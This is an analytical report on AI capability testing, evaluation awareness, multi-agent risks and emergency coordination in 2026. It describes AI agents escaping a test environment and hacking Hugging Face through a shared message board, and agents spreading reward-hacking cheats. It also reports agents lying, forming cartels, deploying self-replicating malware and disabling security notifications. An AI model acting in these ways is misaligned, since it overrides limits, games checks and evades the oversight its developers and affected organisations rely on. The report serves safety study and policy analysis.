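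More attempts do not help if they all use the same poor tools or instructions. Suppose that before a test, the probability that the model has an ability is p, and that the testers' elicitation would bring out the ability, if it exists, with probability s. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and testers would elicit it 95% of the time when it is present, their failure to elicit it lowers the probability to about 5%. If they would elicit it only 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 37.5%. The testers would report the same result in both cases, and they seldom know their own success rate.

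Testers cannot know whether they have found the most a model can do, because somebody may find a better method next year. Goemans and colleagues note that developers are increasingly replacing the question "what is the model capable of?" with a narrower one about what an actor with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. For example, testers can imitate a group with three programmers and a modest budget. This gives the test a defined target, though testers may still miss a trick that such a group would find.

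Successes can also mislead, because a model that gets the answer by cheating shows an ability, but perhaps not the one the testers meant to measure. AISI monitors its cyber tests for cheating and treats the number of cases it detects as a lower bound. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

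### Tests are running out of difficulty

To set an upper bound on a model's ability, testers need tasks that it fails even with strong elicitation, and few such tasks are left. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber test, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and it was completed the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours without human help.

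AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right about the models' abilities. But the simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show how often the same attack would work against a company with defenders.

AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. As ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports, AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons in cybersecurity had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models were well ahead of that trend. At this rate, the time horizon doubles in the five months it takes to build a test like the one the Astra models completed. AISI's longest time-horizon task takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the strongest models start to fail.

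Tests with longer tasks are expensive because testers have to pay experts to do the tasks first. If two experts each complete fifty 32-hour tasks, they do 3,200 hours of skilled work. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task, come closer to what testers want to know, but they can take months, and a newer model may be released before the results are ready.

When tests can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, companies can end up relying on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out such abilities in earlier models. To judge whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said it could not. The researchers knew the model well, but their employer wanted to release it, and no outsider can repeat the measurement.

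### Gains from more inference

Even if testers elicit everything a model can do at release, users may get more out of it later. Goemans and colleagues divide current gains that don't come from changes to the model itself into three kinds: inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

Inference gain comes from running the same model for longer or more times, so anyone who can pay for the computing can add it. If a model finds a working attack in 3% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. At a few dollars per attempt, a hundred attempts would cost a few hundred dollars, which a criminal could still afford.

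Making extra attempts only helps if the user can recognise a success. That is easy in hacking, where an attack either gets in or doesn't. In biology, checking each answer might take weeks in a laboratory, so extra attempts should help a novice less.

The most striking example Goemans and colleagues cite is Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, when it used recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model repeatedly combines several of its draft answers into better ones. Qwen3-4B's weights take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on a good laptop. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

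According to ITPro, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its 2026 time-horizon tests so that it can compare them with earlier models. Without that limit, which an attacker has no reason to follow, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

### Gains from better scaffolds

Systems gain comes from a better scaffold, such as one with more elaborate instructions or several agents that divide the work. Goemans and colleagues also count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a source. Developing a good scaffold takes skill and some computing, but far less money than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

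Most products built on frontier models add little to what the model can already do, and testers can include the standard tools in their own set-ups, but the exceptions matter more. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Several outside groups have since built systems that help find flaws automatically. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage.

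The size of the systems gain depends on the task, the scaffold and the model, so there is no general figure for it. Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to add less as models improve, while complex arrangements of agents may add more. A developer who uses last year's method to estimate the gain could therefore get too low a figure for this year's model.

### Gains from restricted assets

Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer and testers do not have, such as classified data on pathogens, a collection of undisclosed software flaws, or specialised military hardware. Governments hold most of these assets and may be able to combine them with a model at little cost, while others cannot buy them.

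The evidence on how much specialised data can improve a model is old and indirect. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and others, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, for the finding that such data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^28 on the relevant task. This is an example of what is possible, not an average, and models in 2023 were much weaker. A model that has already learned most public information might gain less from another ordinary dataset, but could still gain a great deal from secret information.

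Testers can prepare for some of these gains. Forecasting is most promising for gains from inference, where performance tends to follow a curve as the number of tokens grows. The effect of a scaffold that nobody has invented yet is harder to predict. For restricted assets, developers can work with the national security agencies that hold them, although a result with one agency's data is weak evidence about results with another's.

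### Learning after deployment

More inference, better scaffolds and restricted data can all leave a model's weights unchanged, but continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge while in use, would typically change them. Today's language models are mostly static because of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a model worse at old ones.

If researchers find a way for models to keep learning after release, a model that was safe when tested could become unsafe later. A malicious user could feed it harmful data, or it could lose some of its safety training while learning something useful. The test results would then apply to weights no longer in use. If each customer's copy learned separately, developers would also have many models to test. They could retest periodically, but how often they should do so would depend on how quickly the models change.

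### How much the base model still limits

Experience with extra computation at inference supports the objection that the base model limits how much capability users can add. It did little for earlier models and became worthwhile only after reinforcement learning had taught models to reason at length. Testing the base model therefore still provides evidence about what people will be able to build with it.

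Qwen3-4B, on the other hand, supports the reply from Goemans and colleagues that more people could do harm even if the most capable models stop improving. It performed at a similar level to larger models on a machine that millions of people own, though it did nothing that larger models could not. A developer that tests its newest model learns much more about the most dangerous attacks that might become possible than about how many people can now carry out attacks that were possible last year.

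### When models suspect a test

Some tests, such as alignment evaluations, examine a model's conduct rather than its abilities. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. The result may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that stronger models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. Newer models may therefore easily recognize a test setting that seemed realistic to older ones.

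AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI therefore had almost no opportunity to see how the model behaves when this possibility does not occur to it. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, and neither shows that the model behaved better because of it or would behave worse in real use. Tests can still show that a model has dangerous abilities, since a model that completes a cyberattack in a test is able to do so whatever it suspects. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it could be holding back on purpose.

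Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models' reasoning mentioned being tested during tests and during ordinary work. They matched cases from a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. These mentions distinguished tests from real work fairly well, but far from perfectly.

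All six models then did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

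Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This is arguably more worrying than AISI's 96%, because it concerns awareness that changes what the model does. But the forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how large the change is or whether it is for better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot adjust Anthropic's other safety results to account for the effect.

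Testers can make their tests more realistic. AISI built one that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models were substantially less likely than in the standard version to consider that they might be in a test. Each improvement may work only until the next generation of models.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's own staff were measuring the models' cyber abilities in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account.

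| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend it to have |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity, but its significance does not reach the people who later handle the security response |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the service, which deletes the messages, and resumes cyber tests. The agents set up a new message board |
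| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose it is |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the work of three researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but its agents copied some private test data into a public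 dataset. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but by sharing discoveries and computing, they achieved more than any one of them could have alone.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators used an open-weight model instead.

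OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. It locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The agents were trying to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Testers need very hard tasks to set an upper bound on ability, but the agents kept looking for other ways to get an answer instead of giving up. Many continued even after they had what they needed for a full score, because they had read in public material about the test that a correct answer alone might not be enough. OpenAI's version required only a correct answer, so days of further hacking could not have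 raised their scores.

Elicitation also contributed. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum abilities. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Testing with those protections would have been much safer but revealed less about what the model could do for someone who got around them.

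OpenAI should have monitored these tests despite that trade-off. It already had systems that read models' reasoning and raise an alarm, and used them on many training runs but not on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring need not limit what a model can do in a test, so testers can measure maximum ability and still watch for trouble.

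### Risks that come before release

A rule that applies at release would not have prevented this incident, because the main model was never going to be released. Other tests have caused similar harm. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had not tried to escape. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with internet access, and one model stopped when it detected that it was on the real internet.

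AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then standard for its cyber tests. CBS News reports that agents created false identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade people to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes such as tighter control of internet access and monitoring during tests, which AISI made before resuming most testing around the start of October.

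Legislators have been slow to account for harm during testing. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report only incidents that happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack happened during testing, so the requirement would not have covered it. This may be because the bill's text dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

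Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 to warn that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release. They added that some of these models may never reach the public, and that governments may learn what the models can do only after a long delay. At OpenAI, each researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year.

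A model used this way may have access to a company's code, computing and security systems, which few outside customers could give it. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. AISI is also concerned that agents will produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, so companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check the work. An undetected error could affect the next generation of models before anyone outside the company has tested the current one.

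For these risks, a company would need to test a model and put safeguards in place before giving it tools or internal access. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not it plans to release the model. AISI intends to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring and on openness about automated research. For now, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they follow their own rules.

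## Risks that arise between systems and between companies

OpenAI's agents were each supposed to be working alone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A test of a single agent would have revealed little about what 700 of them would do once they could exchange messages. Models that pass tests individually can still cause harm together because agents influence one another, many services depend on the same model, or a failure in one system spreads to others. The affected organisations then have to respond together, and few have planned how.

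### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. For example, two self-driving cars both aim to avoid a crash but may have learned different conventions about which one gives way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing by agents that are supposed to compete.

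Two agents that faithfully serve their owners will still clash if the owners want incompatible things. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents in one codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

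Training against one kind of failure can cause another. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without either.

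People can also divide a harmful task among agents so that no single agent's part looks harmful. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 had it break the operation into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that reliably refuses harmful requests offers little protection if the requests it receives look harmless.

It is less clear how much more agents can do as a group than separately. Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software flaws per token as independent ones. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond. The Hugging Face attack fits this view because agents there used methods that other agents had discovered.

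The group may also have made the agents behave worse. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. Anderson quotes one agent's reasoning, which gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to find the shared message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so we cannot tell from the incident how many well-behaved agents the group would have led to misbehave.

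### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this kind of influence directly. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

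Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, although this total counts some agents again in each round. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 80% of the total.

When Luna agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates submitted in the previous round. The system labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

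In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

The size of the effect depends on the setup and the model. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, and Luna agents cheated 44% of the time even when the record contained none.

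| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may reflect better training, but an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one set-up may not carry over to another.

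Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass. Vaid found support for both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A company that catches a cheat should therefore probably also remove it from the shared record, although Vaid has not tested this.

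To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network included one agent planted to cheat and 64 planted to be honest, and the system did not label any submission as accepted. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

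Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about one that had been accepted.

All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit was also less persistent than one would expect from the main results. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

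Similar behaviour has appeared in more realistic work. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, filed complaints and boycotted the task without human prompting. Cheating can therefore spread outside Vaid's set-up, though Vaid's percentages may apply only there.

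Developers could test for this before release by giving agents access to one another's graded work, but few do. In August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. These were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Shared flaws and cascading failures

Systems can also fail together without communicating. Goemans and colleagues call it a monoculture when one or a few models become dominant, so that a subtle flaw in them appears everywhere.

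Suppose ten banks each use a model that misses 10% of fraud schemes. If the models are different and their errors are independent, the chance that a given scheme gets past all ten banks is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the banks all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10%. Each bank misses 10% of schemes on average in both cases, so testing each bank separately would not reveal the difference. But with a shared model, a criminal who finds one scheme that works can use it against every bank.

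The same problem affects safeguards that rely on one model to watch another. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, because something that leads an agent astray might also mislead a monitor with similar weights. He is particularly concerned about large numbers of agents working in the same environment, such as an AI company's main code repository. One harmful feature of that environment could affect all of them at once. An advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct a flaw for every customer who uses it through the developer's own service.

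In a cascading failure, one system's mistake becomes another's input. The failure can spread even if the systems share no flaw and each responds reasonably to what it receives. For example, trading agents might each follow a sensible rule to sell when prices fall quickly. If one sells by mistake and the price drops, others sell too, which lowers the price further. Goemans and colleagues name financial markets as a place where widespread use of agents could produce this snowball effect. Finding the problem in advance would require testing the agents together, but no single company controls all the agents in a market.

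### Who can act, and what they know

Responsibility for these failures is hard to assign because the companies in the supply chain control and see different things. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) traces the chain from developers to deployers, then to the institutions that adopt their products, and finally to the public. Most preventive work happens near the start, while the risk of harm accumulates towards the end.

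| Actor | What it can change | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the filters and who has access | What tools and data customers connect to the model, and what happens to its output |
| Cloud provider | Who can rent computing, and how much | What a customer's software is doing and why |
| Deployer | The agent's tools, permissions and human supervision | How the developer trained the model, and what has gone wrong for other deployers |
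| Affected organisation | Its own defences | Which model or company is behind a problem |

In July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Identifiers for agents would help in such cases if the agents carried them.

The law must also define when a company that modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider, the EU AI Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 9.6×10^25 FLOP, that is more than 3.2×10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

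This protects small companies from heavy duties when they make minor changes, but training compute is a poor measure of how much risk a modification adds. Better scaffolds and more inference use no training compute, so a company could use them to make a system much more capable without becoming the model's provider. The company might still have duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but those depend on what the system is for. The original developer may know nothing about the change.

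### Preparedness as a public good

Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies don't adequately cover what happens next. The policies set out when a company will strengthen its own safeguards, but contain little about how it would work with other companies, infrastructure operators and governments in an emergency. These organisations might therefore discuss their plans for the first time during a crisis.

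Mengesha attributes this to incentives. Preparedness is a public good, meaning its benefits are spread across many organisations while its costs fall on the few that provide it. Suppose a company could spend $10 million on an emergency team that would save it and 19 other companies $1 million each. The team would be worth $20 million in total, but the company that paid for it would lose $9 million. Each company would prefer that another pay, so perhaps none would. The incentives to race ahead of competitors make this problem worse.

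Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise plan gives them less flexibility in dealing with regulators and competitors, and false alarms damage their credibility. They also have less reason to prepare a joint response when they are unsure whether others will join.

To reduce that uncertainty, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, maintained by a public authority. It would work as follows:

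1. An independent panel with rotating members chooses a set of emergency scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for the scenarios. The plan states what would trigger a response, what the organisation would then do and what resources it has set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
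4. Organisations with good plans receive benefits, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing. They may also have to post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when their trigger is met.
5. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be widely available, while access to the plans would be limited to the organisations that need them. A first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha would start with one country, or with a small group of companies or allied governments, because a global registry is unrealistic while rival states distrust each other.

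Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, perhaps under pressure from the companies. Organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, or treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation. The bond could also encourage the vagueness the registry is meant to remove, as fines under California's SB 53 may do. The authority would have to reject vague plans, which would be difficult if filing were voluntary.

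### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 partly tests Mengesha's argument. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and researchers using AI had found two flaws in it that let attackers take over servers without a password. No AI system caused the emergency, but companies and governments had to coordinate quickly, and they had already agreed on a plan.

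The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, had known about part of the problem for two years. According to @IT's Japanese report *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a developer noticed signs of it in 2024 while addressing the findings of a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and the proposed fixes could have broken existing software. The security team repeatedly tried and failed to agree on a fix.

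Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes how that changed after the security company Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI then spent two months coordinating researchers, PHP developers, security companies and government agencies as they prepared a fix in secret. The table combines these reports with Amazon's later findings and the timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the Foundation's account.

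| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit at the Foundation's request |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI independently report the first flaw |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports another way to attack |
| 17 October | Someone attempts the attack on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online, with a wrong release time and severity score |
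| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward from 22 to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of the attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly detects the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

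Access to the fix was uneven. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that distributors of Linux, the operating system on many servers, received the fix early so they could prepare updates. A volunteer-run repository had no update ready on release day. Most website owners learned of the danger only after the leaks began, and had no fix to install for most of a day.

At least one leak happened because the request for secrecy never reached the person who posted the information. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes a self-employed consultant who posted about the flaws on a public forum. The consultant's contact had said there was no embargo, and had heard the same from someone else. Such mistakes are more likely in large groups. If 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it, the chance that it gets out is about 63%. Mengesha's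 registry would involve the same trade-off between including everyone who needs to act and keeping sensitive plans secret.

Chainguard's early release was a different kind of failure because it was deliberate. It let attackers compare the fixed software with the old version and work out what had changed more than six hours before most users could update. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, which relays an interview with Politico, reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but argued that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Others disputed this. Lorenc conceded that it is unclear how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo.

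He may have been partly right. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports an attempt on Amazon's decoy server four days before the fix was released. But this does not show that attackers had broken into real websites, and the PHP Foundation's director said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix.

An if-then plan would have helped most here. The group had agreed on a release time but had no rule for when to abandon it. It could have agreed in advance what evidence of an attack would end the embargo, who would judge that evidence, and how quickly everyone would then release the fix. Chainguard would have had someone to take its evidence to, and Amazon would have had a reason to look for early attempts and report them.

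Governments reacted quickly once the flaws were public. The FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider taking their systems offline. According to TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı*, the Netherlands shut down DigiD, its login system for government services. Norway's Feide, a login system for schools and universities, also went offline. Closing these systems could block access to services that did not have the flaw, creating a small cascade. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists London's Metropolitan Police and parts of Wikipedia among the other closures. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the emergency.

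About three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Some experts concluded that the threat had been exaggerated. The attack was harder on real servers than in a demonstration, partly because a standard protection randomises where programs sit in memory. The shutdowns and rapid updates may also have prevented some break-ins, but there is no good way to tell how many. More cases have since come to light. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government.

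The emergency supports Mengesha's claim that preparedness is underfunded. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Thousands of companies make money from websites that run on PHP, but each can use PHP without paying for its security. AI has also increased the security team's work. @IT reports that since July the team has published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

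The Foundation described the two-year delay as a structural failure. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*, a Czech report, lists the Foundation's planned reforms. The security team will be able to decide by majority vote instead of consensus, and the Foundation's leaders will get involved earlier in difficult cases. The Foundation has also asked companies and public institutions that rely on PHP for long-term funding.

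These reforms and a registry would do little about neglected servers. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer officially supported. On 19 November, as PHP prepared another round of critical fixes, Cybernews reported that more than half of the over 50 million servers exposed in October still had not installed the first round. Their owners are unlikely to file emergency plans with a public authority, and some may not know that their servers run PHP.

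## Why developers and states fail to coordinate on restraint

The people who prepared the PHP fix in secret all wanted it to succeed, but they still failed to follow one plan. Restraint in AI development is harder to agree on, because each developer or state may gain by breaking a promise that it wants the others to keep. The difficulty depends on how much each would gain from racing while its rivals hold back, and on how soon those rivals would notice.

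### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers each choose either to restrain themselves, by taking longer over safety work, or to race. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one developer in two versions of this game.

| Game and choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |
| Assurance game: restrain | 3 | 0 |
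| Assurance game: race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust does not help, because racing raises a developer's payoff by 2 if it is certain its rival will hold back, but by only 1 if it expects its rival to race.

In the assurance game, a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its haste could cause a disaster that ruins it too. Its best choice is now to do whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. Two developers that want mutual restraint may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will restrain itself.

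In an assurance game, it may be enough for developers to announce their plans and let others check them, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to penalize cheating. Public statements are poor evidence of which game developers are in, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also benefits from persuading its rivals to slow down.

### How detection sustains restraint

Developers interact repeatedly, so the threat of a future race can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both start by restraining themselves, and both race forever once either catches the other cheating. The payoffs are T (5) for cheating, R (3) for joint restraint and P (1) for joint racing. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in any one round, and δ the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one.

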